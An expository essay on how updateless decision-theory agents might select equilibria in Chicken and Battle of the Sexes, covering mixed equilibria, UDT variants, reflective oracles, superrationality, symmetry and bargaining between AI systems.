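# Equilibrium selection in Chicken and Battle of the Sexes for updateless agents

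## The two games and the agents who play them

Chicken and Battle of the Sexes are standard examples in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. In Chicken, usually described as two drivers speeding towards each other, each player goes Straight or Swerves. Each wants to go Straight while the other Swerves, and both going Straight is the worst outcome. In Battle of the Sexes, both players want to match, but each prefers a different match. The traditional story is about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Each game has several equilibria, meaning combinations of choices where neither player would gain by changing only their own, and the players disagree about which equilibrium is best. Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium players will or should reach.

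An updateless agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility according to its prior, even after it has learned more. A policy specifies what the agent does for every possible observation, and a prior is the probabilities the agent assigns before it learns the relevant information. This approach does well in problems with one agent. But two updateless agents playing Chicken must each choose a policy based on what they expected before learning anything about the other, and it is not obvious what would lead them both to the same equilibrium.

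### Payoffs and equilibria

The players are Row and Column, and Row's payoff comes first in each cell. The payoffs are utilities, so a player who is uncertain about the other player prefers the action with the higher average payoff.

| Chicken | Column: Swerve | Column: Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row: Straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

| Battle of the Sexes | Column: A | Column: B |
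|---|---|---|
| Row: A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row: B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a quick method for finding the equilibria that involve no randomness. The reader underlines Row's best payoff for each action of Column, and Column's best payoff for each action of Row. Any cell with both payoffs underlined is a Nash equilibrium.

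In Chicken, Row does best by going Straight if Column Swerves, for a payoff of 4, and by Swerving if Column goes Straight, for a payoff of 1. The same is true for Column with the roles reversed, so the two equilibria without randomness are the outcomes in which one player goes Straight and the other Swerves. If both Swerve, each gets 3, which is the highest total in the table, but this is not an equilibrium because either player could get 4 by going Straight instead. In Battle of the Sexes, the two equilibria without randomness are the outcomes in which both players choose the same option.

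Each game also has a mixed equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which players choose their actions at random, independently, with set probabilities. A player has no objection to randomizing between two actions only if they are equally good, so the way to find a mixed equilibrium is to ask what the other player would have to do to make them equally good. Suppose Column goes Straight with probability p. Then Row expects

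- 3(1 − p) + 1p = 3 − 2p from Swerving, and
- 4(1 − p) + 0p = 4 − 4p from going Straight.

These are equal when p = 1/2, and each is then worth 2. The same calculation for Column gives the same answer. So in the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, each player goes Straight half the time, each of the four outcomes (including the crash) occurs a quarter of the time, and each player's average payoff is 2.

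In Battle of the Sexes, suppose Column plays A with probability q. Row expects 2q from A and 1 − q from B, which are equal when q = 1/3. Column therefore plays its favourite, B, with probability 2/3, and by the same reasoning Row plays A with probability 2/3. They match on A with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and on B with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so they match 4/9 of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 2/3.

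Somewhat oddly, Column's payoffs, not Row's own, fix the odds at which Row randomizes. Schwarz's version of Chicken has much harsher payoffs: 0 each if both Swerve, 1 for the player who goes Straight and −1 for the other if only one Swerves, and −10 each for a crash. In its mixed equilibrium, each player goes Straight only one time in ten, and both are indifferent between Straight and Swerve. The harsh crash payoff lowers the rate of Straight that makes the opponent indifferent.

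The mixed equilibrium also ranks differently against the pure equilibria in the two games. In Battle of the Sexes, it is worse for both players than either match, since it gives each an expected payoff of 2/3 and even the less favoured match gives 1. In Chicken, it gives each player an expected payoff of 2, which is more than the 1 a player gets by Swerving while the other goes Straight. A player who expects to be the one who Swerves would therefore prefer the mixed equilibrium, even though it sometimes leads to a crash.

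### What the players can work out from the game alone

In some games, common knowledge of the payoffs and of both players' rationality can be enough to determine what the players do. If one of Column's actions is worse than another whatever Row does, Row can rule it out and respond to what remains. Neither Chicken nor Battle of the Sexes has such an action, so each player's best action depends on what they believe the other will do. In Chicken, Row should go Straight if Column is more than half likely to Swerve. In Battle of the Sexes, Row should play A if Column is more than one-third likely to play A, while Column should play A only if Row is more than two-thirds likely to.

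Schwarz raises the problem of where such a belief would come from, using the example of two friends who want to end up at the same party and agree about which party is better. Each will go to the worse party only if more than 60% confident that the other will go there, which requires confidence that the other is more than 60% confident, and so on. These beliefs are coherent at every level, but it is hard to see how a rational agent could have arrived at them, or what in the agent's evidence rules them out.

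Treating the other player's actions as equally likely does not help much. In Battle of the Sexes, a Row who gives each action probability 1/2 plays A, and a Column who does the same plays B. Each can work this out about the other, so neither can go on believing in even odds. If Row then switches to B to match Column, and Column switches to A to match Row, they again choose different actions. In Chicken, even odds are at least consistent, since they are the odds of the mixed equilibrium, but a player who holds them is indifferent between the two actions and has no reason to go Straight exactly half the time. According to Schwarz, predictions of equilibrium play need the extra assumption that each player can reproduce the other's deliberation, or at least its end point. Players who have met before might manage this from experience. If updateless agents both follow a precise rule of choice,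 each might instead be able to run that rule from the other's position.

### Updateless choice

Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment from Vladimir Nesov's post of that name, illustrates the rule. In the version on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this work first appeared, a perfect predictor called Omega flips a coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has come up tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

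An updateful agent revises its beliefs on new information and then picks the best action by the revised beliefs. It sees that the coin landed tails and that paying costs $100 for nothing, so it refuses. An updateless agent compares policies using its prior, which gives heads and tails equal probability. Paying on tails is worth 1/2 × (−$100) + 1/2 × $10,000 = $4,950, and refusing is worth $0, so it pays even though it knows the coin landed tails. If someone had offered the updateful agent a binding contract to pay on tails before the flip, it would have signed. Nesov's set-up rules this out because the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed.

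Wei Dai proposed the general rule, later named updateless decision theory (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory* in 2009. Dai pictures the agent as a piece of code and the world as a larger program that runs this code, perhaps in several places. On receiving an input, the agent chooses the output that would make the world programs it cares about go best. It never deletes the programs that its input seems to rule out, but it can ignore those in which its output makes no difference, and in ordinary cases this has the same effect as updating. In Dai's example, the agent watches an urn of five red and five white balls being emptied and forecasts the colour of each ball. The policy with the best average score is to forecast the share of red among the remaining balls, as a Bayesian would. An updateless agent therefore still responds to evidence, by following the policy that is best according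 to its prior.

After observing x, Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, outputs the action a with the highest expected utility under its prior, conditional on "my code outputs a on observing x". An agent that follows this rule can fail to coordinate with itself. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates this with another coin. Someone flips it, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. The agent should take $20 in both cases. But suppose that a UDT 1.0 agent's prior gives probability q to its taking $10 in the other case, and that it sees no link between the two choices. It then expects 10q from taking $10 and 20(1 − q) from taking $20, so it takes $10 if q is above 2/3.

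UDT 1.1 fixes this by choosing a policy, which is a complete mapping from observations to actions. It finds the policy with the highest prior expected utility before using its observation to look up the action. The best policy is "$20 either way", so it takes $20 regardless of what it previously expected itself to do. Loosely speaking, UDT 1.0 had an equilibrium selection problem with its own counterpart, and UDT 1.1 removes it by choosing for both at once.

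### Players who share one utility function

Choosing for everyone at once can also work between separate agents if they want the same thing. In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Vladimir Slepnev considers games whose players all share a single utility function. Slepnev points out that if every player follows UDT, they are in a Nash equilibrium, and no other combination of policies would give any of them more in expectation. This is because they follow the combination of policies with the highest expected value of the shared utility, so no player can do better by departing from it.

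Slepnev illustrates the difference between the two versions of UDT with two games. In both, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons, and always win equal amounts. In the first game, they win $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. This game has two equilibria without randomness. UDT 1.0 finds the better one, at least if Alice and Bob run the same code and receive the same observation, because the agent can prove that if every copy seeing this observation presses button 2, each wins $200. In the second game, an experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the instructions may differ. They win $500 each if both obey, $100 each if only one does, and nothing if neither does. This game has only one equilibrium, but UDT 1.0 may miss it. An agent told to press button 1 cannot easily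 prove what follows from pressing it, since the prize also depends on the other player, who may have received a different instruction. UDT 1.1 considers the policy "press whichever button the experimenter names", proves that it yields $500, and obeys.

Slepnev concludes from this that UDT 1.1 makes more equilibria reachable and is not a method of equilibrium selection. Abram Demski, who has written a good deal on updateless choice, disagreed in the comments. In Demski's view, UDT 1.0 gets the $200 only because of an assumption about how Alice's and Bob's choices correlate, and guaranteeing it reliably would require selecting a joint policy. The disagreement seems to depend on whether one models the agents as proving theorems or as holding probabilistic beliefs about their own behaviour, as Slepnev also said. In both accounts the agents reach the better equilibrium, because Alice and Bob agree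 on which one is better.

If two combinations of policies tie for best, the players still need a common way of breaking the tie, which Slepnev treats as a technicality. Another commenter objected that a player needs assumptions about the others, because if Bob has for some reason decided to press button 1, Alice does best to press button 1 as well. Slepnev accepted the weaker wording that a player is justified in assuming the others use UDT, and admitted to wavering on the whole idea.

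The argument doesn't apply when the players have different utility functions, because there is no single utility to maximize. In Battle of the Sexes, Row's utility is highest when both play A, and Column's is highest when both play B. If each computes the best combination of policies by its own utility and carries out its own part, Row plays A, Column plays B, and both get 0. In Chicken, the same procedure leads both players to go Straight. Slepnev suggests extending the argument to games in which some group of players can jointly enforce every member's highest expected utility. That would cover the stag hunt, where both hunters do best by cooperating on a stag but each must trust the other to turn up. It would not cover Battle of the Sexes or Chicken. In Chicken, neither player can enforce a payoff of 4 alone, and they cannot both get 4.

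Two updateless agents may also struggle to coordinate because their priors differ. An updateless agent coordinates with its other possible selves because they all reason from the same prior. Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that there is no good reason to expect two separate agents to share a prior. People's expectations tend to agree because they have spent a long time learning about the same world. Two agents that each set aside what they have learned may lose that agreement.

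### Should decision theory cover games at all?

Demski takes this failure as a sign that decision theory is missing something. On the view Demski calls "naturalistic", game theory should be an application of decision theory, not an extension of it, with no special reasoning about other agents. Another player is part of the environment, like the weather, and a good account of choice under uncertainty should already cover how to deal with it. Schwarz's textbook starts from a similar view, that a player should maximize expected utility as in any other decision and that games require no new decision theory.

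The usual definition of a Nash equilibrium fits badly with this. It describes players who already respond correctly to each other, as if each somehow knew which equilibrium they were in. There are often several equilibria, so it is fair to ask how the players would know. A lone decision maker also faces uncertainty, and no single strategy is best in every environment, but there is still a best strategy given what the agent believes. Demski finds that analysis fairly satisfying and thinks game theory has no equally satisfying one.

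Slepnev replies that game theory never required special reasoning, because it applies however players reason, and even if they don't reason at all. It applies to the side-blotched lizard, whose three mating variants hold each other in check without any thought. When players do reason, game theory still shows that none of them can reason their way out of a situation unilaterally. Slepnev therefore regards it as an upper bound on every possible decision theory. A comment under the post on UDT and Nash equilibrium makes the same point more bluntly: reducing game theory to decision theory would be like going back from Einstein to Newton.

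Slepnev and Demski disagree partly because they are asking for different things. Slepnev is surely right that no rule guarantees Row a good result in Battle of the Sexes whatever Column is like. If some opponents insist on A and others on B, Row's best choice depends on which kind it has met. Demski grants this, but says the aim was always to find a way for an agent to think about games, not a best player. This would include a way to form sensible expectations about another agent of the same kind. Slepnev's argument doesn't rule that out, though there might be no single way to do it. Slepnev expects a "zoo of solutions", and Demski also gives that a significant probability.

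### Reflective oracles

Demski's best evidence for the naturalistic view is a construction in *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) that deals with a regress. If Row predicts Column by running Column's program, and that program predicts Row by running Row's, neither computation ever finishes. Self-prediction could also lead to paradox, since a program that could predict its own action could then do the opposite.

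In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions ordinary programs cannot. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does machine M return 1 with a probability above p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. It answers yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. This prevents a paradox when a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 is above 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the machine returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and random answers are allowed.

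An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two actions. It rescales its payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, builds a test machine that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the expected utilities of the two actions, and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. If the oracle answers yes, action 1 is at least as good as action 0. In Chicken, let action 1 be Straight, with the payoffs divided by 4. If Column goes Straight with probability p, Row's test machine returns 1 with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2p)/8. This is 5/8 if Column is sure to Swerve and 3/8 if Column is sure to go Straight. At p = 1/2 it is 1/2, and the oracle may randomize.

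Only three patterns of oracle answers are consistent. The oracle can send Row Straight and have Column Swerve, do the reverse, or answer both players at random with even odds. These patterns produce the game's three Nash equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that agents who choose in this way play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions correctly, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. This is a success for the naturalistic view, because the agents treat each other as ordinary parts of the world and maximize expected utility, and Nash equilibrium follows without being assumed.

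This does not help with equilibrium selection, however. Both players maximize expected utility under all three oracles, so nothing in their calculations favours one oracle over another. The oracle determines the equilibrium, and the agents don't choose the oracle. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Slepnev was excited by reflective oracles at first, but became less so after noticing that the oracle would need a "will of its own" to get anything better than mutual defection in that game. Demski mentions a variant, the cooperative oracle, that would steer players towards equilibria close to Pareto-optimal among the Nash equilibria. Pareto-optimal here means that no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for another. A standard like that would exclude the mixed equilibrium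 in Battle of the Sexes but keep both equilibria in which the players match. In Chicken it would exclude none of the three equilibria, because the players disagree about which of any two is better.

Letting the players learn each other's strategies does not by itself determine which equilibrium they reach. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies Bayesian players who meet in an endlessly repeated game and start out uncertain about each other's strategies. Such players can learn to predict each other if each prior gives some positive probability to what the other actually does, a condition known as a "grain of truth". This condition is hard to meet because the strategies a player considers possible must include best responses to beliefs about those same strategies. Using a common reflective oracle,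 Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that meets it and contains every computable strategy. They show that play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which each player is within a small margin of the best achievable result. But repeated Chicken has several equilibria, including one in which Row always gives way and one in which Column always does. Which one the players end up near depends on their priors and on the oracle they share.

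The analysis above applies to agents that use causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its effects and holds the other player's behaviour fixed. UDT is closer to evidential decision theory, which asks what the agent should expect on learning that it had taken the action. This difference can change which outcomes are stable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) analyses Bayesian agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and so treat their actions as evidence about what similar agents will do. Such an agent cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, which no Nash equilibrium of that game allows. In general, these agents converge on "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent's policy is the best one by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with the others'.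 The equilibria for updateless agents may therefore differ from the three in each game above, depending on how similar each player takes the other to be.

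## Why symmetry does not pick an equilibrium

If two updateless agents follow the same rule, each can treat its own choice as a guide to the other's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this can be enough for both to cooperate. The same argument does not lead to an equilibrium in Chicken or Battle of the Sexes, even though each game looks much the same to both players, and even when the agents are perfect copies of each other.

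### The argument from similarity

Douglas Hofstadter named this way of reasoning "superrationality" in 1983. Oesterheld illustrates it with a donation game in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. Twenty people who cannot communicate each send in the letter C or D. Sending C gives each of the other nineteen $2, and sending D gives the sender $5. Each person therefore gets $5 more by sending D, whatever the others do. Yet everyone gets $38 if they all send C, compared with $5 if they all send D.

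Now suppose all twenty are exact copies in exactly the same circumstances and decide deterministically. Then no two of them can choose differently, so each copy is choosing between $38 and $5 and should send C. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the same reasoning leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection as possible outcomes, and both players prefer mutual cooperation.

*Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) explains that this departs from Nash equilibrium by treating the other player's strategy as correlated with the player's own instead of as fixed.

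For updateful agents, the argument also requires that they not know too much about what the others will choose. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who is very good at predicting replies tells a participant that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The participant's own choice now provides little further evidence about theirs, so an updateful agent defects. If all the participants are updateful and hear such predictions, they all defect. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have wanted before hearing the prediction, so it still sends C. Updateless agents are therefore unusually good candidates for superrational cooperation, which makes their failure in Chicken more striking.

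### What identical reasoners cannot do

Both pure equilibria of Chicken require one player to go Straight and the other to Swerve. Suppose Row and Column run the same deterministic program on the same input. They will make the same move, so either both go Straight and get 0 each or both Swerve and get 3 each, and they cannot reach either pure equilibrium. More intelligence or goodwill would not help, since they would fail to reach one even if both were willing to accept either.

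Row's program can't settle on the rule "Row goes Straight and Column Swerves" and count on Column to reach the same conclusion. Oesterheld considers a participant called Dennis who tries something similar in the donation game, with the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The others have no reason to adopt this rule. Dennis makes the exception because it benefits him, and by the same reasoning a participant called Dana would conclude that everyone except Dana should cooperate. Likewise, if Row chooses a rule because it favours Row, Column will choose one that favours Column, so both will go Straight and crash.

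The obstacle disappears if the copies receive different inputs after they have fixed a policy. Oesterheld adapts a puzzle of Hofstadter's in which a trillionaire writes to twenty people and promises a billion dollars to each person who replies, provided that exactly five do. If the letters are numbered 1 to 20 on the back, exact copies can decide before turning them over that only numbers 1 to 5 will reply. Two copies about to play Chicken could likewise both adopt the policy "Straight if I turn out to be Row, Swerve if I turn out to be Column", which produces a pure equilibrium. Before the copies learn their roles, the policy's expected payoff to each is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. This is less than the 3 each gets from always swerving, but the policy would be better if mutual swerving gave each only 2.

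To use this method, an agent needs a prior that makes it equally likely to end up as either driver. Two separate agents who have each cared about their own payoff from the start have no such prior. Updatelessness leads an agent to make sacrifices for its other possible selves, which do not include the other driver.

### The best common rule

Copies with identical inputs can still randomize. Each can roll its own die, so they use the same probabilities but may get different results. The superrational choice is then the set of probabilities that is best if both players use it. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2021) calls a player who chooses this way a "mixed Kantian agent". In a symmetric two-player game with payoff matrix A, such an agent picks the probabilities y that maximize yᵀAy, which is each player's average payoff when both use y.

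In Chicken, let both go Straight with probability s. Each expects

3(1 − s)² + 1·(1 − s)s + 4s(1 − s) + 0·s² = 3 − s − 2s².

This falls as s rises from 0, so the best common rule is always to Swerve, and each gets 3. If each player gets 2 instead of 3 when both Swerve, the expression becomes 2 + s − 3s². It peaks at s = 1/6, where each gets 25/12, or about 2.08. Randomizing helps here because the players get 5 between them when exactly one goes Straight and only 4 when both Swerve, so some risk of a crash is worth taking.

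In Battle of the Sexes, if each player chooses their own favourite with probability f, they match on Row's favourite with probability f(1 − f) and on Column's with the same probability. A player gets 2 from matching on their own favourite and 1 from matching on the other's, so each expects 3f(1 − f). This is highest at f = 1/2, where each expects 3/4.

None of these rules is a Nash equilibrium. The table shows what a player could get by departing from the rule while the other player follows it.

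| Game | Best common rule | Payoff to each | Best lone deviation | Deviator's payoff | Payoff in the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Always Swerve | 3 | Straight | 4 | 2 |
| Chicken, if both swerving pays 2 | Straight with probability 1/6 | 25/12 | Straight | 10/3 | 4/3 |
| Battle of the Sexes | Favourite with probability 1/2 | 3/4 | Favourite | 1 | 2/3 |

If only one player deviates, the player who keeps to the rule gets 1, 5/6 and 1/2 in the three games respectively. If both deviate, both get 0 in all three.

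Copies and deviators respond to different incentives. If both players always Swerve in ordinary Chicken, a player who raises its probability of Straight by a small amount ε gains about ε, because it sometimes gets 4 instead of 3. If the other player makes the same change, the first player also loses about 2ε, because it sometimes gets 1 instead of 3. Copies always change together, so each loses about ε overall, whereas a deviator changes alone and gains about ε while the other player loses about 2ε. This conflict cannot arise when all players receive the same payoff, and *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) shows that the best symmetric strategy is then also a Nash equilibrium.

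The trillionaire's game has the same weakness when the letters carry no numbers. Oesterheld calculates that the best common rule is to reply with probability 1/4. There is then about a 20% chance that exactly five people reply, and each participant has about a 5% chance of winning. Someone who knew that the other nineteen were following this rule could raise their own chance to about 20% by replying for certain.

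None of this matters for exact copies, because a copy cannot deviate alone. An updateless agent that is certain it faces a copy should follow the common rule, and in ordinary Chicken it does fairly well by doing so. Still, the rule does not select one of the game's equilibria, because either player would deviate from the resulting outcome if it came to see the other's choice as independent of its own.

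### What counts as the same choice

The result for Battle of the Sexes assumes that the players label their options "my favourite" and "yours". If the options are instead labelled A and B, both players make the same choice in each pure equilibrium, so it seems possible for similar reasoners to reach one. But if each player assumes that the other will make the same choice, Row picks A and Column picks B, just as when each computed the best joint policy by its own utility. Their choices differ, so the assumption was false. Maximising the sum of their payoffs does not select an equilibrium either. If both play A with probability a, the total is 3a² + 3(1 − a)², which has its maximum at both a = 1 and a = 0.

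One can redescribe Chicken in the same way. Each player chooses between "Row's plan", in which Row goes Straight and Column Swerves, and "Column's plan", in which they do the reverse. In both pure equilibria, the players now choose the same plan. If each follows its own plan they crash, and if each follows the other's they both Swerve. So whether an equilibrium requires "different choices" depends on how the choices are described, and the argument from similarity needs a rule for which description to use.

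*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of symmetry that goes back to John Nash. A symmetry is a one-to-one relabelling of actions that keeps each player's actions together, possibly assigning them to another player, and leaves the payoffs unchanged. In Battle of the Sexes, the only symmetry that swaps the players turns Row's A into Column's B and Row's B into Column's A, so each player's favourite becomes the other's favourite. Swapping only the players or only the actions would give Row the wrong payoffs. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017) make the general point that one cannot work out which strategies are symmetric separately from which players are.

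An older definition of symmetry is stricter about labels. According to *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry* (2013), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used a framework in which all players must have the same strategy labels. By that standard, Battle of the Sexes is symmetric when the strategies are labelled "favourite" and "other", but not when they are labelled "A" and "B".

The formal definition determines which descriptions treat the players alike, but it doesn't imply that two actual agents' choices are linked under those descriptions. For example, suppose two copies of a program receive the same payoff table, but one also receives "you are Row" and the other "you are Column". Their inputs differ, and how their outputs relate depends on how the program handles that difference.

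Shared labels can also help players coordinate. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which two players each name a colour and score only if they match, with 12 points each for yellow, blue or green and 10 for red. If the players have no shared way to tell the three better colours apart, they can do no better among those than pick at random, which yields 4 points on average, so both should choose red. If they do have one, they could both pick the same better colour and get 12.

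Unequal payoffs remove the symmetry. Suppose that matching on A is worth 3 to Row instead of 2. Row then values its favourite match three times as much as the other, while Column values its favourite only twice as much. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, but rescaling multiplies all of a player's payoffs by the same number, so it cannot make these ratios equal. The players face different problems, and neither can infer that the other will reach the corresponding conclusion. An order of moves has a similar effect. *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation* discusses a game that is symmetric between its two players until someone writes it as a sequence of moves, and suggests that the likelier equilibrium then depends on who moves first.

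### Yudkowsky's regress

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose "timeless" decision theory was a forerunner of the updateless approach, described this limit early on in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a post about problems he could not solve. He points to a regress behind cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A sensible player doesn't cooperate merely because it predicts that the other will, since it could then do better by defecting. It cooperates only when the other player will cooperate if and only if it does. The other player applies the same test, so each player's decision depends on how the other's decision depends on its own, and so on without end.

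In the Prisoner's Dilemma, symmetry ends the regress because each player expects the other to reason the same way about the same problem and reach the same conclusion. Yudkowsky also had an answer for cases where the set-up makes the other's behaviour depend on one's own choice, as in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box and leave a second one behind. Yudkowsky wrote that the theory had no general way to resolve the regress outside these two kinds of case.

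In Chicken, if Column simply responds to its prediction of Row, Row can treat Column's behaviour as a function of its own, go Straight, and get a payoff of 4. Column would like to do the same to Row, which creates a regress. The players can end this regress by appealing to symmetry, but then both swerve. That outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because each player would gain by going Straight if the other's choice were fixed.

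Commenters under the post questioned even the easy case. One pointed out that two players with provably identical strategies can still act differently, because two draws from the same probability distribution can differ. This is harmless in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where neither player needs to randomize, but it is the whole difficulty in Battle of the Sexes. Another thought that inferring "X will decide as I do" from "X is like me" requires stronger proof of likeness than humans could have.

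### Harsanyi and Selten's requirement

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the economists Harsanyi and Selten proposed criteria for selecting a single equilibrium as the solution of any noncooperative game, meaning a game without binding agreements. They wanted the solution to depend only on the game's mathematical structure, so the solution of a symmetric game must treat symmetric players alike.

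Requiring a symmetric equilibrium rules out the pure equilibria in both games, because swapping the players turns one into the other. Only the mixed equilibrium is left. The requirement can always be met, since Nash proved that every symmetric game has at least one symmetric equilibrium. But in these games the mixed equilibrium gives both players less than the best common rule, which is not an equilibrium because a player could gain by deviating from it alone.

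Tewolde and colleagues use Chicken to show that both keeping and abandoning symmetry can lead to bad outcomes. Their payoffs are the harsh ones also in Schwarz's textbook, where a crash gives each player −10. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player gets −0.1 on average (the paper prints 0.1, but the payoffs it lists give a negative number), which is less than the 0 each would get if both always swerved. If the players instead abandon symmetry and each looks for an asymmetric equilibrium, each may choose the one it prefers, and they crash.

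When the payoffs are unequal, Harsanyi and Selten's theory can choose a pure equilibrium. If neither equilibrium is better for both players, the theory compares how risky they are. For each equilibrium, it multiplies what the two players would lose by deviating alone, and it selects the equilibrium with the larger product. In the standard Battle of the Sexes, the products are 2 × 1 for A and 1 × 2 for B, a tie. If Row's payoff from matching on A rises to 3, the products are 3 and 2, and the theory selects A. This only helps players who both use the theory and know that they both do, since a different theory could select B just as precisely.

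Another odd consequence of tying the solution to the structure of the game alone is that players must ignore earlier moves that could settle which equilibrium to play. Suppose Row can either take a sure payoff of 1.5 or go on to play Battle of the Sexes. Harsanyi and Selten require the game to have the same solution wherever it occurs, so playing is worth 2/3 to Row, and Row should take the 1.5. If Row plays anyway, Column might conclude that Row is aiming for 2 and intends to play A. But under the theory, Column must treat Row's decision as a mistake and still randomize.

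### Chicken against a rock

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, argues that no decision theory could be ideal and also lead to a unique outcome in every game. In Chicken against a rock with "Straight" written on it, an agent using any sane decision theory Swerves, since 1 is better than 0. If an ideal theory, X, led to a unique outcome in every game, the outcome when X plays Chicken against itself would have to be symmetric. For instance, the two players might let a coin that both can see decide who goes Straight, which is worth 2.5 to each of them with the payoffs used here. But the rock gets 4 against X, which is more than X gets against itself. Kosoy concludes that the outcome should depend on the players' priors, and that no prior is best against every opponent.

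The argument also holds without symmetry. When X plays itself, the two copies cannot both get 4. Even if one copy went Straight and the other Swerved, the one that Swerved would get 1, less than the 4 a rock gets against X. So if a strategy Swerves against rocks, its two copies cannot both do as well against each other as a rock does against it. This sharpens Slepnev's point that no rule guarantees a good result against every opponent.

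This does not mean that rocks are better players. Against a rock, another rock gets 0 and X gets 1. Suppose X can recognize rocks, and that two X players both Swerve and get 3 each. In a population where a share r are rocks, a rock averages 4(1 − r) and an X player averages 3(1 − r) + r. Rocks do better only when they make up less than half of the population. Wei Dai, discussing the example with Kosoy, also noted that a rock is not a decision theory. Dai was asking whether an agent with one theory would have good reason to adopt another, and a rock cannot make that decision.

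An updateless agent might also question the first step. X should clearly Swerve for a boulder that rolled onto the road by accident. It is less clear that X should Swerve for a driver who locked the steering wheel because they predicted that X would give way, since a policy of going Straight might have deterred them. The argument therefore seems sound as a case against a universal best player, but weak as advice on how to treat an opponent who has chosen to commit to going Straight.

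### Whether bargainers are correlated at all

So far we have assumed that the two agents are alike. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that we cannot presume this, even for very capable agents. DiGiovanni discusses bargaining between advanced AI systems and disputes the idea that they would all make fair demands because each would see its own decision as determining the others'.

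Two agents with the same decision theory can still use different decision procedures. They may model the situation differently, focus on different evidence about each other, or approximate ideal reasoning in different ways, and any of these differences could break the link between their choices. Even capable agents may not converge on the same procedure, because, DiGiovanni argues, what works best in bargaining depends on whom one bargains with. Agents that have met different opponents, or that start with different priors about them, could end up with different procedures without either having made a mistake.

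An agent may also have a motive to break the link between its decision and its counterpart's. If it can decide independently and is confident enough that the counterpart will concede, it gains by doing so and demanding more. In Chicken, this means going Straight against a player who still reasons superrationally, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3.

Oesterheld had examined a related idea, that an agent might rewrite itself to do the opposite of what others do, and saw nothing to gain from it. An agent whose choices are not correlated with the others' can defect without rewriting itself, and one whose choices are correlated should expect the others to rewrite themselves too. The second point is also an argument against trying to break a correlation, and it seems decisive for exact copies. It is weaker for agents that are merely similar, because one of them may think of breaking away when the other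 does not.

In Chicken, even a modest correlation between the players' choices can favour swerving. Suppose Row thinks Column will make the same choice as Row with probability r, and will otherwise certainly Swerve. Swerving is then worth 3 to Row and going Straight is worth 4(1 − r), so Row should Swerve if r is above 1/4. With the harsher crash payoff of −10, anything above 1/11 is enough. In Battle of the Sexes, correlation doesn't help a player choose between its two actions. If both players choose their own favourite, or both choose the other's, each gets 0. The chance of a matching choice therefore doesn't favour either action, and Row has to decide using its beliefs about an independent Column.

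In the comments, a reader called interstice objected that agents might have other reasons for moderation. An agent could read its counterpart's source code and see that it would refuse a high demand, or could have evidence that most agents accept only roughly fair terms. DiGiovanni agreed that these possibilities are important but thought they could also give agents reasons against moderation. An agent committed to a high demand can hope that its counterpart will read *its* code and give in. And if some agents are committed to high demands, insisting on fair terms with everyone is risky.

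Interstice also argued that agents using causal decision theory would benefit from committing in advance to act like updateless agents, and that the bargaining problems would then not arise. DiGiovanni replied that such commitments help when others can see them and respond, but do not make two agents' procedures similar, as the argument from correlation requires.

DiGiovanni does not think updatelessness solves the selection problem. It can save an agent from a foolish commitment, such as one it made only because it had overlooked a fair compromise. But knowing the other side's demand weakens an agent's bargaining position, so two updateless agents may both refuse to act on that knowledge. They are then back in a simultaneous game of Chicken, where each has more reason to go Straight the more probability its prior assigns to the other Swerving, and the two priors may not agree.

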